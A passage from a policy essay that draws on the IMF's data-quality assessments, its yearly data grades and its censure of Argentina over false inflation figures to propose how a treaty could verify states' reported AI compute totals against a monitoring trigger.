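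The official total is much more likely to use dense speeds than sparse ones, because if it used sparse speeds throughout, it would be well below even the estimates that leave out smuggling. With dense speeds, the total is above both estimates that exclude smuggled chips and below both that include them, so the ministry may be counting some smuggled chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so a data centre could report its capacity without fear of prosecution there, and a total in EFLOPS would not reveal which chip models it had. The official total may instead include older and weaker chips that both estimates leave out.

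This is only partly reassuring, because any official total between 1.5 and 2.8 million H100e would have fallen within Epoch AI's range. If China had 2.2 million and its officials had left out 600,000, the comparison would look the same.

Outside estimates also change as news comes out. When American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers, ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. In December 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips amounting to more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). An H100 draws about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. If the 1.5 gigawatts include this equipment, they equal about 1.1 million H100s, or more H100e if many of the chips are newer models. That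 would be well above Epoch AI's central estimate, although it covers almost another year of smuggling.

### The United States has nothing to assess

The United States publishes no national total for AI compute, probably because nobody in the government has the job of counting chips. The Star's article attributes the gap to private companies, which own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways. But private companies also produce most of GDP, and the government manages to measure that.

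The prerequisites are otherwise strong. The Census Bureau can compel firms to answer its economic surveys and must keep their answers secret. In October 2023 an executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large AI clusters to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An assessor would rate the general legal environment well, but would rate responsibility for this statistic as "not observed".

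The integrity of American statistical agencies is little help in judging a compute figure, because none of them compiles one. The remaining headings, from method to accessibility, would not apply. The DQAF therefore yields many faults for China, which publishes a figure, and few for the United States, which doesn't. A treaty body that ranked countries by the number of bad ratings would reward countries for not publishing.

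Even official institutions use private estimates where official figures are missing. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to compare computing capacity by country, and describes the Chinese part as a lower bound. Estimates cited in The Star, including one from Stanford University, range from 50 to 75 percent of world capacity. If the world has 20 million H100e, that range is 10 to 15 million, and the 5 million difference is more than twice China's official total.

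This hardly matters for the invented trigger, because even the lowest estimate is ten times the threshold. It would matter greatly if the treaty had higher thresholds, or if China agreed to publish its figure only in exchange for an American one of similar quality.

An American office would find it much easier to count chips by location than by user. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served firms headquartered in China, and none would say. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, but ChinaTalk was still calling for the rule in 2026.

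### What an assessor would miss

The DQAF is good at finding weak methods and a lack of independence. Even a desk exercise finds two Chinese bodies reporting different totals, a change of precision, and a doubling that needs an explanation. None of this is an accusation, so a government can correct the faults without admitting that it lied.

A dishonest state whose statistics office follows good procedures would be much harder to catch. Suppose the state with 1,050,000 H100e has a modern statistics law, well-trained staff and a published method, and releases its figures on time. Before the returns reach the statisticians, the defence ministry removes those from a military site with 110,000 H100e. The office carefully compiles the rest and reports 940,000. Its staff could answer every question honestly, because they have never seen the missing returns.

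The IMF's review acknowledges that assessors depend on the authorities' willingness to provide information that is not public. Assessors of a compute total could ask to compare it with import records or electricity use, but the same government would supply those too. An IMF team finished a data mission in Greece on 12 November 2002, two years before Eurostat reported the errors in the country's deficit and debt figures. The visit evidently didn't stop the false figures, though the dates don't show what the team suspected.

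The ratings would usually still be useful when they were published, because laws and methods change more slowly than stocks of chips. At China's reported growth rate, a country's compute would increase by about three-quarters in the seven months between an average mission and its report. A treaty would have to change the terms of the visit, though, so that governments near the trigger could not decline a mission or block its report.

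A certifier could use the ratings to decide how much error to allow for. If a state's own agencies disagreed by 10 percent, for example, the certifier could add 10 percent to the reported total before comparing it with the trigger. A report of 940,000 H100e would then count as 1,034,000, and the stricter duties would apply. For an office with excellent ratings, the margin might be only 3 percent, so the same report would count as about 968,000 and stay below the trigger. The rule would be reasonable for honest states, but it would also give the smallest margin to a government that hid chips while running an excellent statistical office.

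## The yearly review: Article IV consultations and data grades

The IMF now rarely sends missions to assess a country's statistical methods, but its economists grade most members' data every year as part of the Article IV consultation. A compute certifier could copy this routine by visiting each large holder of AI chips soon after the holder submits its yearly report.

### From the visit to the Board

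Before a visit, the country team writes an internal policy note with its planned advice and a draft grade for the country's data. The Statistics Department compares this grade with those of similar countries.

In India's latest consultation, for example, the team held meetings in four Indian cities from 4 to 18 September 2025, according to the IMF's *India 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). The team, which included one economist from the Statistics Department, met the central bank governor, senior finance officials and people from private firms. Staff finished their report on 6 November and the Executive Board discussed it on 21 November. The published version includes a reply from India's Executive Director, who represents the country on the Board.

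The Board considered the Indian report 64 days after the visit ended. For China the gap was 65 days, from 10 December 2025 to 13 February 2026, according to the dates in the IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026).

A compute review at the same pace would barely fit between a state's report on 31 March and the start of the stricter duties on 1 July. If a two-week visit began on 10 April, the certifier's board would discuss the result around 27 June. The team would have only ten days to study the state's figures before the visit.

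A government can also slow or limit the IMF's process. The IMF needs a member's consent to publish the staff report, and its *Policy Papers* page mentions a public list of members whose consultations are more than 18 months overdue. A treaty could not leave other governments waiting like this, so it would have to treat a state that kept postponing the visit as above the trigger.

### What staff can ask to see

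IMF staff can insist only on the data that members must supply under Article VIII, Section 5. They can ask for anything else that would help their analysis, but the government may decline. The report on India, for example, says that more detail on trade in services would be useful. A refusal can lower the country's grade if the missing data matter to the analysis.

The corporate exception also means that staff can't insist on seeing the company returns behind a total. But they can test whether official figures agree with each other. Under the IMF guidance note of January 2026, they check whether the borrowing from banks in the government's accounts matches the lending to government in the banks' accounts. Different officials usually compile the two figures, so comparing them may reveal a false one.

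A compute team could likewise check installed chips against imports and power capacity, but a total 10 percent too low could easily pass these rough checks. The team would also need the company returns, which the model reporting clause already requires from large holders.

### How staff arrive at a grade

The current Data Adequacy Assessment dates from early 2024. Its questionnaire has 18 questions on national accounts, prices, government finance, foreign trade and payments, banking and finance, and the consistency between them. An earlier version had 30, but the departments that run consultations worried about how long it would take. For each question, the team picks one of four answers to rate whether some feature of the data, such as coverage or timeliness, is good enough for its analysis.

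| Grade | Score | Meaning | Where staff must discuss the weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Adequate | Data annex to the report |
| B | 2 | Some shortcomings, but broadly adequate | Data annex |
| C | 3 | Shortcomings that somewhat hamper the review | Data annex and main text |
| D | 4 | Serious shortcomings that significantly hamper it | Data annex, main text and staff's closing appraisal |

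A spreadsheet turns the answers into scores and takes the median for each sector. The team can override a sector's median if one weakness matters more than the others. It must then disclose the original grade in a footnote and explain the change, which two other departments must approve.

The spreadsheet also calculates a median across all the questions, but the team chooses the overall grade. The team might give a heavily indebted country a C because its budget data are poor, even if its other statistics are good. If the overall grade differs from the median, the team has to explain why.

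The Statistics Department informs these judgements by giving each team a factsheet that marks features of the country's data green or red, based on comparison with international standards or other members. The IMF keeps the factsheets internal, and staff may not show the marks to the government without the department's consent. Readers of the final report therefore see the team's opinion but not the more mechanical test that informed it. A compute certifier should publish both the opinion and the test results, as far as secrecy allows, because governments bound by the result would want to know how much of it was opinion.

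### Two figures in one report

For China's government debt, IMF staff use their own estimate, labelled as such, instead of the official figure. Their report puts the debt at 117 percent of GDP in 2024, while the Chinese authorities put it at 68.7 percent.

IMF staff and the Chinese authorities disagree about what counts as government. Chinese local governments have set up thousands of companies that borrow to pay for roads and other projects. The finance ministry counts only the part of this debt that local governments explicitly back. IMF staff follow the IMF's statistical manual and define government by what an entity does. Their figure for the companies' debt is about four times the ministry's estimate of explicitly backed debt. The authorities replied that the companies' operational debt belongs only in stress tests.

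Both figures can appear in the same report because no obligation depends on either. Staff base their advice on 117 percent, and China can keep using 68.7 percent. If a treaty imposed a duty at 100 percent, someone would have to choose between them. A compute certifier would face that choice whenever its own estimate and the official total fell on opposite sides of the treaty's threshold. Labelling the estimate clearly would help readers but would not settle whether the state had to admit monitors.

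### Why the grades tend to be generous

In 2022 more than 85 percent of country teams rated their country's data adequate or broadly adequate. This figure comes from the IMF's *Review of the Framework for Data Adequacy Assessment for Surveillance* (2023), for which staff counted the grades in the latest consultation reports. The guidance note wrongly attributes it to a 2016 report by the IMF's evaluation office, which predates the figure. The review goes on to cite that report for a separate point, that grades tended to be better than the data deserved, and the guidance note evidently conflates the two findings.

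Most countries' data might really be good enough, so the 85 percent does not prove leniency by itself. The evaluators' finding that teams paid too little attention to data quality is better evidence. Teams also worried that a poor grade would damage their relationship with the government and make their own analysis and advice less credible. The data appendix had little influence because governments and the Board largely ignored it.

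*Data and Statistics at the IMF* (Jerven 2016), a background paper for the evaluation, found the same problem in low-income countries. Even those with several serious shortcomings were rated "broadly adequate". Such shortcomings can be very large. In April 2014, for example, Nigeria raised its GDP estimate by 89 percent after updating a base year of 1990. The IMF's previous report had put tax revenue at 20 percent of GDP, which would be about 11 percent on the new estimate.

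Nigeria's revision also showed how easily people mistake the IMF's support for certification. The head of the IMF team told reporters that it wholeheartedly endorsed the efforts to improve the country's statistics. Bloggers soon reported that the IMF had endorsed the numbers. The IMF's Statistics Department had advised Nigeria to delay publication because the work was incomplete, and had stressed that the IMF has no authority to endorse GDP figures. People would probably misread a B grade for compute data in the same way, especially if the state was just below the trigger.

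The 2024 system was partly a response to these criticisms. It split the old bottom grade into C and D so that fewer teams would settle on B, and it moved the data annex into the main report. The 85 percent figure describes the old system, so it can't show whether teams have since become more candid. The economists who grade the data still need the government's cooperation on the next visit, so they still have reason to be lenient. Under a compute treaty the pressure to be lenient would be greater, since a poor grade could bring inspectors into the country's data centres.

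### India's C and B

In November 2025 the IMF gave India's data a B overall and its national accounts, which include GDP, a C. The answers behind three of the sector grades show how much information the median can leave out.

| Sector | Answers | Median | Published grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| National accounts | Coverage C, detail B, timeliness A | B | C |
| Prices | Coverage C, timeliness A | B | B |
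| Government finance | Coverage C, detail of budgets B, detail of debt A, consistency B, timeliness C | B | B |

The formula gave India's national accounts a B. IMF staff changed it to a C and explained in a footnote that they had put more weight on coverage. India was still calculating GDP with a base year of 2011/12. It also used wholesale prices to remove inflation from the figures, and its estimates of GDP based on production and on spending sometimes differed considerably.

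Staff did not override the grade for prices. India's consumer price index used a basket of goods from 2011/12 that probably no longer matched what people bought, but the figures came out promptly. The grade was the median of only two answers, which is halfway between them, so prompt publication offset the old basket. Government finance kept its B even though India had published no consolidated accounts for central and state governments since 2019.

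The C had little effect on the IMF's own analysis, because staff still used the official figures throughout. It attracted more attention in India, where Scroll ran the headline *India's GDP, other national accounts data given 'C' grade by IMF*. India received the C only because staff did not accept the formula's result.

India's Executive Director, Urjit Patel, replied in a statement to the Board, stressing the overall finding that the data were broadly adequate. Patel argued that a producer price index might make little difference in some sectors, because India's wholesale prices already exclude taxes. An expert group was working on such an index anyway. Patel also noted that the central bank regularly publishes the states' main budget figures. Outside the government, a report covered in IANS's *IMF's grading of India's data overlooks key points* argued that the grade was unfair.

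Much of the criticism concerned a GDP series that India planned to replace in February 2026. The new series would use a base year of 2022/23, newer surveys and better methods for removing inflation. Patel welcomed the staff's assurance that they would reassess the grades once the new series was published. However, the IMF country page for India still listed the November 2025 report as the latest, even though the page already included growth projections from July 2026. The C was therefore still India's most recent published grade at least five months after the new series was due.

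A compute grade that lasts a year could become too low or too high before the next review. A state that fixed its records in February might still have to admit monitors because of a poor grade from the previous spring. Another might keep a good grade after opening several data centres that its office had not yet learned to count. The certifier would need to regrade a state whenever the state changed its method or its stock of compute grew sharply.

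### How a median could hide the decisive figure

Suppose the certifier used the IMF's formula to grade five figures from a state that reports 940,000 H100e. The questions and answers are invented.

| Figure | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of large data centres | A | 1 |
| AI chips made in the country | A | 1 |
| Imports and exports of AI chips | B | 2 |
| Compute that its companies rent abroad | B | 2 |
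| Compute installed in the country | D | 4 |

The middle score is 2, so the state gets a B, even though it got a D for installed compute, the only one of the five figures that the trigger uses. Using the average instead would also give a B, because the five scores add up to 10. The state would keep its B even if its trade figures also fell to a D. On the IMF's full questionnaire, a country could get eight Ds and ten Bs and still have a median of B.

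This is a reasonable starting point for the IMF, whose economists use many statistics and can often work around a bad one. They can also override the result, as they did for India's GDP. But a treaty that relied on overrides would depend on candour from the officials with the most reason to avoid a quarrel.

A simple remedy would be to ignore the other four grades and use only the one for installed compute. That would catch the D, but it would treat a state with 300,000 H100e as harshly as one with 940,000, although the same weakness matters much less far below the trigger. A better rule would measure each weakness in chips:

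> For each weakness in the reported total, the certifier shall estimate the largest amount of compute, in H100e, that could be missing as a result. It shall add these amounts to the total, counting no chip twice. If the sum exceeds the trigger, the state counts as above it.

Suppose the reviewers find that the state's office received no returns from some foreign-owned data centres, which could hold up to 50,000 H100e. Suppose they also can't trace another 40,000 H100e of imported chips to any building. Adding both amounts raises the state's total from 940,000 to 1,030,000, and the stricter duties apply. A state that reported 300,000 and had the same two gaps would count as having 390,000, well below the trigger. Either state could reduce the addition by supplying the missing returns before 1 July.

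This rule would extend the model clause's addition for uncounted chips to gaps that the reviewers find themselves. Unlike a percentage margin based on the office's ratings, it would not reduce the addition for an office with excellent procedures but incomplete returns. It would not cover a secret site that left no trace in the records, which only inspectors might find.

Reviewers could still be lenient about the amounts. If they cut the addition from 90,000 to 50,000, the total would be 990,000 and the state would escape the stricter duties. The model clause would limit this by requiring a method published in advance. As a further safeguard, officials who did not take part in the visit should set the amounts. The certifier could also adopt the IMF's rule on overrides, so that any change would need a second department's approval and a footnote giving the original number.

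## Acting on false figures: the IMF's procedure and the Argentine case

Reviewers can add missing chips to a state's total only if they know roughly how many are missing. A government that sends a false figure and stands by it is a harder problem. The IMF can in principle expel such a member, but it appears to have issued a declaration of censure, a milder step, only twice, against Argentina in 2013 and Venezuela in 2018.

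### From first suspicion to expulsion

The IMF's guidance note sets time limits for the early stages of a case. A Board decision from 2004, last amended in 2024, governs the later stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff inquiry | The country team asks the government for an explanation. If that fails, it brings in the legal, policy and statistics departments after a month. | Four months |
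| Pre-letter stage | Staff inform the IMF's management, seek help from the member's Executive Director and may send a mission. | Six months |
| Letter | The Managing Director warns the member of a report to the Board. | Two months to send it, then at least one month for a reply |
| Report | The Board considers whether the member is in breach. | 90 days |
| Remedial actions | The Board tells the member what to put right. | Set by the Board, normally no more than 90 days for data still missing |
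| Declaration of censure | The Board names the steps that the member has failed to take. | Set by the Board |
| Loss of access to loans | The Board bars the member from the IMF's general resources. | Possible once the member misses the deadline in the censure |
| Suspension of voting rights | The member can no longer vote on IMF decisions. | At least six months after the loss of access |
| Compulsory withdrawal | The Managing Director starts proceedings to expel the member. | At least six months after the suspension |

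The time limits for the steps up to the letter add up to twelve months. Staff may take longer over a complicated case, but the member's time to reply should still end within 18 months of the start. Staff should move faster if a government plainly has the data and refuses to hand them over. The limits run from when the country team notices a problem, so they don't cap how long false figures can go undetected.

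The Board does not have to impose a sanction when it finds a breach. It can extend a deadline or ask for further measures instead. The most severe sanctions also require large majorities. Under the IMF's founding treaty, suspending a member's voting rights takes 70 percent of all votes, and expelling a member takes 85 percent. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, so it can block an expulsion alone. If a compute treaty copied these majorities and gave more votes to states with more chips, the largest holders could protect themselves from both sanctions.

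A government that has withheld data can end the case by handing them over, but if it has supplied inaccurate data, the case continues even after it corrects them, unless it lacked the capacity to do better. The Board can still find a breach after the correction and demand changes to prevent another.

A compute treaty would need this rule even more than the IMF does. Suppose a state reports 940,000 H100e, keeps monitors out for a year, and admits to 1,050,000 when the certifier asks questions. If the correction closed the case, the state would have avoided monitoring for a year without penalty.

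The IMF must announce the Board's decisions in these cases, including a decision to issue a warning before censure. It doesn't have to announce the staff's inquiries, so the public may hear nothing for the first year or more.

### How Argentina's inflation fell on paper

Inflation in Argentina had been rising since 2003, and subsidies and price controls failed to stop it. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that the government tried to find out which shops the national statistics office, INDEC, used for its price survey. In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC and dismissed the people who compiled the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7 percent that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30 percent.

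The best-known test of the official figures comes from Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*. From October 2007 to March 2011, software made a daily record of the prices on the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries, covering about 20,000 products per retailer. Cavallo averaged the price changes within each category of goods and, in every country but Venezuela, combined the categories using the weights in the official index. He then compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods.

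The method worked well in countries where there was little reason to doubt the official figures. In Chile, online inflation averaged 3.00 percent a year and official inflation 3.19 percent. Even in Venezuela, where prices were rising much faster, the averages were 27.43 and 29.38 percent. But in Argentina they were 20.14 and 8.38 percent. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35 percent.

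Cavallo looked for innocent explanations. A second Argentine supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, also showed much higher inflation than the official index. So did the 597 products that had been under government price controls at some point. An index of 45 basic foods, matched to the official basket for measuring extreme poverty, rose 91 percent, against 31 percent in INDEC's version. When a farmers' strike emptied shelves in March 2008, online food prices jumped, but INDEC's index for the same basket hardly moved.

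The data leave out rents and most services and cover less than half of the consumer price index by weight. But these omissions can't explain the gap, because Cavallo compared the data only with the matching part of the official index.

The simplest way to reproduce the official figures was to take a third of the online inflation rate. Cavallo therefore suspected that somebody was changing the totals at the end of the process, where only a handful of people would see it, instead of altering thousands of individual prices. An assessor who checked how INDEC collected prices might have found little wrong. The false figures also distorted other statistics. Replacing the official food prices with online ones raised the estimated share of Argentines in extreme poverty in early 2011 from 2.5 to 6.69 percent.

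A compute certifier could test outside estimates in the same way. It would first apply its method, perhaps based on electricity use and customs records, to countries whose chip counts it trusted, and then to a state it suspected. But Argentina's false figures were unusually easy to detect because official inflation was less than half the online rate, whereas the online averages for Chile and Venezuela were only 6 or 7 percent below the official ones. Outside estimates as rough as Epoch AI's would not reveal that a state had hidden a tenth of its chips.

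### Fines for private economists

Economists, private firms and provincial governments in Argentina published their own inflation rates, which were well above INDEC's. In February 2011 several economists received official letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they continued. The International Statistical Institute's *Update on the Situation with the Argentine CPI* (2012) put the fines at $100,000 or more and mentioned anecdotal reports that people who gave their names faced heavier fines or had their offices closed.

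Most of the economists stopped publishing. Seven provinces, which depended on federal money, also announced they would drop their own estimates. The government could not stop Cavallo's project, because its software ran abroad and collected data from public websites.

A government that wanted to hide its chips could likewise threaten local analysts who counted data centres, probably by citing national security. A compute treaty could forbid such threats, but the certifier should still rely mainly on evidence available outside the country, such as satellite images and suppliers' export records.

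### More than five years of deadlines

The IMF first tried cooperation, announcing a joint project with Argentina in 2010 to build a new price index. The project stalled, and Cavallo suspected that the government had agreed to it only to avoid sanctions. In July 2011, four and a half years after the intervention at INDEC, the Board found Argentina in breach for supplying inaccurate data on inflation and GDP.

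| Date | The Board's decision | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Finds a breach | |
| 1 February 2012 | Regrets the absence of progress on prices and calls for specific measures | 180 days |
| 17 September 2012 | Issues a statement of concern | "Without delay" |
| 1 February 2013 | Issues a declaration of censure | 29 September 2013 |
| 9 December 2013 | Sets out new actions in three stages | End of March 2014, September 2014 and February 2015 |
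| 3 June 2015 | Extends the process by a year | Managing Director's report by 15 July 2016 |
| 31 August 2016 | Accepts the GDP figures but wants more information on prices | Managing Director's report by 15 November 2016 |
| 9 November 2016 | Lifts the censure | |

In the statement of concern, quoted in full by the IMF (2012), the Board said progress had been insufficient but noted that talks were continuing. Less than five months later, it censured Argentina and gave the country about eight months to bring both statistics into line with international guidelines (IMF 2013).

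Argentina missed that deadline. The Managing Director could then have asked the Board to cut off Argentina's access to IMF loans, but the Board chose a new timetable. The IMF (2013) explained in December that Argentina had not adopted the required measures but planned to introduce a new national price index early in 2014 and was working on its GDP figures. Argentina published both by the end of March 2014. By June 2015 the Board saw "material progress", according to the IMF (2015), though Argentina had not finished everything due by February.

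A new government under President Mauricio Macri took office in December 2015, launched another consumer price index and revised the GDP series. The IMF (2016) reported in August that the GDP series was broadly in line with international standards, but that the Board needed to see how the price index performed in practice. Ten weeks later the Board lifted the censure. Argentina had been in breach for more than five years and under censure for nearly four.

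### Argentina's defence

The earlier government said that private inflation estimates were flawed because they used small, unrepresentative samples. That was a fair criticism of economists who tracked a small basket of goods, but it hardly applied to an index that covered thousands of products and matched official inflation in other countries.

Argentina's economy minister called the censure "a clear example of unequal treatment and double standards", according to *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures*, an article by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and the World Bank. The government also demanded an extraordinary meeting of the Board of Governors.

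Argentina was the first member to receive such a censure, which made the complaint plausible. It had some substance on GDP, where the IMF mainly objected that INDEC still used the prices and economic structure of 1993. The IMF does not appear to have censured Nigeria, whose base year was even older until 2014. But Nigeria could have pleaded a lack of capacity, and its old method understated GDP, while Argentina's was thought to overstate it. The complaint is much weaker for inflation, since Argentina's government had dismissed the statisticians and the official rate was less than half of what shoppers saw.

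The government also said it could not meet the IMF's deadlines for the new GDP figures. Lord Justice Popplewell (2024) describes the delays in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, an English appeal judgment about Argentine debt. INDEC had begun collecting data for a new base year in 2004, but staff had to digitise and check a paper census, which took until the end of 2008. By then the international manual had changed, and one of the household surveys was so old that INDEC had to repeat it. The results arrived near the end of 2013.

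These delays were probably real. A compute certifier would hear similar explanations, and some would be true. It would help to treat old methods and false numbers as separate cases and allow more time to correct old methods. The IMF applied the same procedure and deadlines to Argentina's price and GDP data, so the government could defend both with arguments that applied to only one.

### What the figures were worth

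Argentina had issued bonds whose payments rose with official inflation. If 1,000 pesos of this debt had followed the official supermarket index from October 2007 to March 2011, it would have grown to 1,350 pesos. It would have grown to more than 2,000 pesos on the online index, so the false figures would have saved the government about a third of what it owed. The actual saving was different because the bonds followed the full consumer price index.

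Some economists saw these savings as the motive. Others pointed to the budget, where a low inflation forecast let the federal government avoid sharing extra tax revenue with the provinces. Cavallo doubted both explanations, because the gains were small next to the damage to the economy. He thought it more likely that the government wanted to hide what it believed was a temporary rise in inflation, and then found it harder every year to admit the truth.

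The false figures may also have cost the government money, through securities that paid out when GDP grew fast enough. Argentina had defaulted on more than $80 billion in 2001. When it restructured the debt in 2005 and 2010, it gave creditors these GDP-linked securities, often called warrants, as a sweetener. They were triggers of much the same kind as a compute treaty would use. A table in the contract set a benchmark for each year, and holders received a payment only if three conditions were met:

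- real GDP, meaning GDP after removing inflation, was above that year's benchmark;
- real GDP had grown faster than the benchmark had grown since the previous year;
- total payments stayed below a cap of 48 percent of the securities' face amount.

The payment was then 5 percent of the amount by which GDP exceeded the benchmark, converted into current prices.

Understating inflation makes real growth look higher. If the value of output rises by 25 percent and prices rise by 20 percent, real output has grown by about 4 percent. If the statistics office puts the price rise at 10 percent, growth appears to be almost 14 percent. Argentina's national accounts used a price measure that rose faster than the consumer price index but more slowly than online prices. When Cavallo used online prices instead, estimated growth in the year to March 2011 fell from about 10 percent to 0.5 percent.

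Argentina had paid about $10 billion on the securities by the time of the judgment of Mr Justice Picken (2023) in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*. It probably owed part of that because of its own false inflation figures, though nobody can say how much without a reliable GDP series for those years. A government that falsifies one statistic to save money can thus lose money on another. Similarly, if a compute treaty imposed duties on states with many chips but also gave them more votes, a state that underreported its chips to avoid the duties could lose votes.

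### The London judgment

On 27 March 2014 INDEC published GDP for 2013 using 2004 as the new base year, as the IMF had been urging. In the new series GDP had grown by 2.93 percent. The government calculated that the benchmark had grown by 3.22 percent, so in December 2014 it announced that it owed nothing for 2013. Four investors sued in London.

The contract provided for a new base year. It adjusted the benchmark as follows:

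> adjusted benchmark = original benchmark × (GDP in new prices ÷ GDP in 1993 prices)

The investors argued that this fraction had to be recalculated every year with that year's GDP. On their reading, the new base year could never affect a payment, because GDP in new prices would exceed the adjusted benchmark exactly when GDP in 1993 prices exceeded the original benchmark, and the same would hold for growth. The government argued that the fraction should be calculated only once, from 2012 data. This would keep the growth rates in the original table but compare them with growth in the new series.

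Picken ruled for the investors because the clause referred to GDP "for such Reference Year", which meant the year in question. The court also awarded interest from December 2014 (Brick Court Chambers, *Judgment against the Republic of Argentina for EUR 1.330 billion*, 2023). Popplewell and two other judges dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024, but a New York court had thrown out similar lawsuits against Argentina that April (Stabroek News, *Argentina loses appeal to overturn 1.7 bln bill in UK securities case*, 2024). According to Maza's *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (2026), the London judgment was final by June 2026, but talks about it had yet to resume and Argentina faced further large claims.

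Picken decided the case on the wording of the contract, so the judgment is not a penalty for false statistics. The investors alleged, as an alternative, that Argentina had produced the 2014 figures in bad faith, but Picken declined to consider this, partly because it was so serious a charge against a state. The €1.33 billion therefore shows how much an ambiguous trigger can cost, even when the new figures are better than the old ones.

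The danger would be just as great in a compute treaty that updated its chip ratings. Suppose the new ratings raise a state's total from 960,000 to 1,100,000 H100e but raise the world total by only 5 percent. If the treaty adjusted its trigger of 1,000,000 H100e by the ratio of the state's own two totals, as the London court did, the trigger would rise to about 1,146,000 and the state would stay below it. If the treaty instead raised the trigger by 5 percent for every state, to 1,050,000, the state would be above it.

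A single adjustment for all states seems better, since the other method would require two sets of ratings for as long as the treaty lasted. Most importantly, the treaty should specify the method before anyone knows who will benefit. It should also leave the timing of new ratings to the council. Argentina controlled when its base year changed, and the investors argued that this gave it an opportunity to manipulate the outcome.

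### Did censure or the election bring the correction?

The argument that the censure worked rests on what happened in 2014. The government had resisted for years, but within 14 months of the censure it produced a new price index and new GDP figures. INDEC released the GDP figures four days before the Board's deadline. The Board found material progress in June 2015, also before the election, so the change of government cannot explain all of the improvement.

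However, INDEC had started work on the new GDP series long before the IMF opened its case, and the survey results it was waiting for arrived late in 2013. The government also had a financial reason to publish the series, which gave it grounds to refuse the warrant payment for 2013. The 2014 price index was a more direct response to the censure, but it did not satisfy the Board.

The election better explains the final correction. The old government stayed in office for almost three years after the censure without fixing its inflation figures, while the new one fixed them in 11 months. Christine Lagarde, then Managing Director, credited the new administration's "extraordinary efforts" (IMF 2016), though she had an interest in good relations with it.

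The censure probably still helped. It gave the new government a list of problems to fix, technical help from IMF staff, and a public way to show that it had fixed them. Without it, the government might have repaired the statistics just as quickly but found it harder to convince lenders that it had. Lenders were also applying pressure. According to the ISI, the rating agency Moody's said unreliable inflation data were holding back an upgrade of Argentina's credit rating.

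The further sanctions were little threat to Argentina. It had paid off its IMF loans in 2006 and was not asking for new ones, so losing access to them, a sanction the Board never imposed, would have changed little in the short run.

Venezuela's case supports the same conclusion. In November 2017 the Board told it to supply missing data, and in May 2018 it censured Venezuela for not doing so, according to the IMF (2018). In March 2019 the IMF paused all dealings with the country because IMF members disagreed about who Venezuela's government was. The IMF (2026) announced that it had resumed dealings only in April 2026, under an acting president. A first priority then was to help Venezuela start producing and supplying the required data again, according to a separate page from the IMF (2026). The censure had not worked in the ten months before the pause, and the pause makes it impossible to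 tell whether it would have worked eventually.

Two cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a treaty body should not expect a public reprimand to sway a government that has already accepted the embarrassment of publishing figures its own citizens do not believe. A government with secret chips would face even less pressure at home, because people do not notice the number of chips on a military base the way they notice food prices.

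### How far a stock of chips grows during a case

The IMF can be patient because a country's inflation rate causes little that is irreversible while the Board deliberates, but a stock of chips can grow several times over in that time. China's official total for AI computing rose by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, to about 2.8 times its earlier level, although better counting may explain part of the increase.

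The table applies that growth rate to the state that reports 940,000 H100e but has 1,050,000. It assumes that the certifier becomes suspicious on the day of the count and follows the IMF's timetable.

| Point in the IMF's procedure | Months since first suspicion | Growth since then | True stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of staff inquiry | 4 | 1.4-fold | 1.5 million |
| End of pre-letter stage | 10 | 2.3-fold | 2.5 million |
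| Managing Director's letter | 12 | 2.8-fold | 2.9 million |
| Latest date for the member's reply | 18 | 4.6-fold | 4.8 million |
| Latest date for the Board to consider the case, if the report follows at once | 21 | 5.9-fold | 6.2 million |

The state would thus have nearly five times the trigger before the Board received a report. The result does not depend on the Chinese figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A stock growing at that slower rate would still be about four times as large after 18 months.

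The actual timetable in Argentina's case was slower. The Board took four and a half years to find Argentina in breach and another 19 months to censure it. At the Chinese growth rate, compute would increase fivefold in those 19 months.

Growth does help the certifier in one way, by making a falsehood harder to maintain. To report 940,000 H100e again a year later, the state would have to hide almost 2 million H100e instead of 110,000. Its true total would be more than three times the reported one, a gap that even rough outside estimates should reveal. Argentina had the same difficulty, since the official index fell further behind shop prices with each year of understated inflation. But a state that only wanted to finish one large training run without monitors would not need to keep the secret for long.

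A treaty could shorten every stage, but a fair hearing takes time, and the accused state would still gain from each delay. It would be more effective to apply the stricter duties while the case was under way. This rule is invented:

> If the certifier has evidence that a party's true total is above the trigger, it shall send that evidence to the party, which has 14 days to reply. The stricter duties then apply unless the reply settles the matter. They end after 60 days unless the council has confirmed that the total is above the trigger.

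The state in the table would have to admit monitors after two weeks, when it had about 1.09 million H100e. The council would decide within 74 days, by which time its stock would have grown by less than 25%. The state would have a reason to cooperate quickly, because delay would only prolong the monitoring.

Some honest states would have to admit monitors for two months because of a mistaken estimate. Rivals might also feed the certifier misleading evidence to get a look inside a data centre. To limit this, only the certifier should be able to open a case, and it should not be able to open a second one on the same evidence. If an intelligence service supplied evidence that it did not want the accused state to see, the certifier would have to do without it or persuade the service to release enough for the state to answer.

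The IMF's final sanctions would work badly in a compute treaty. Suspending a state's vote might matter if the council took decisions the state cared about. Expelling the state would release it from the duty to admit monitors, which is what a government hiding its chips wants. A better last resort would be to keep the state in the treaty and count it as above the trigger for several years, whatever total it reported.

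## When the figure itself has consequences: IMF loans and European deficit rules

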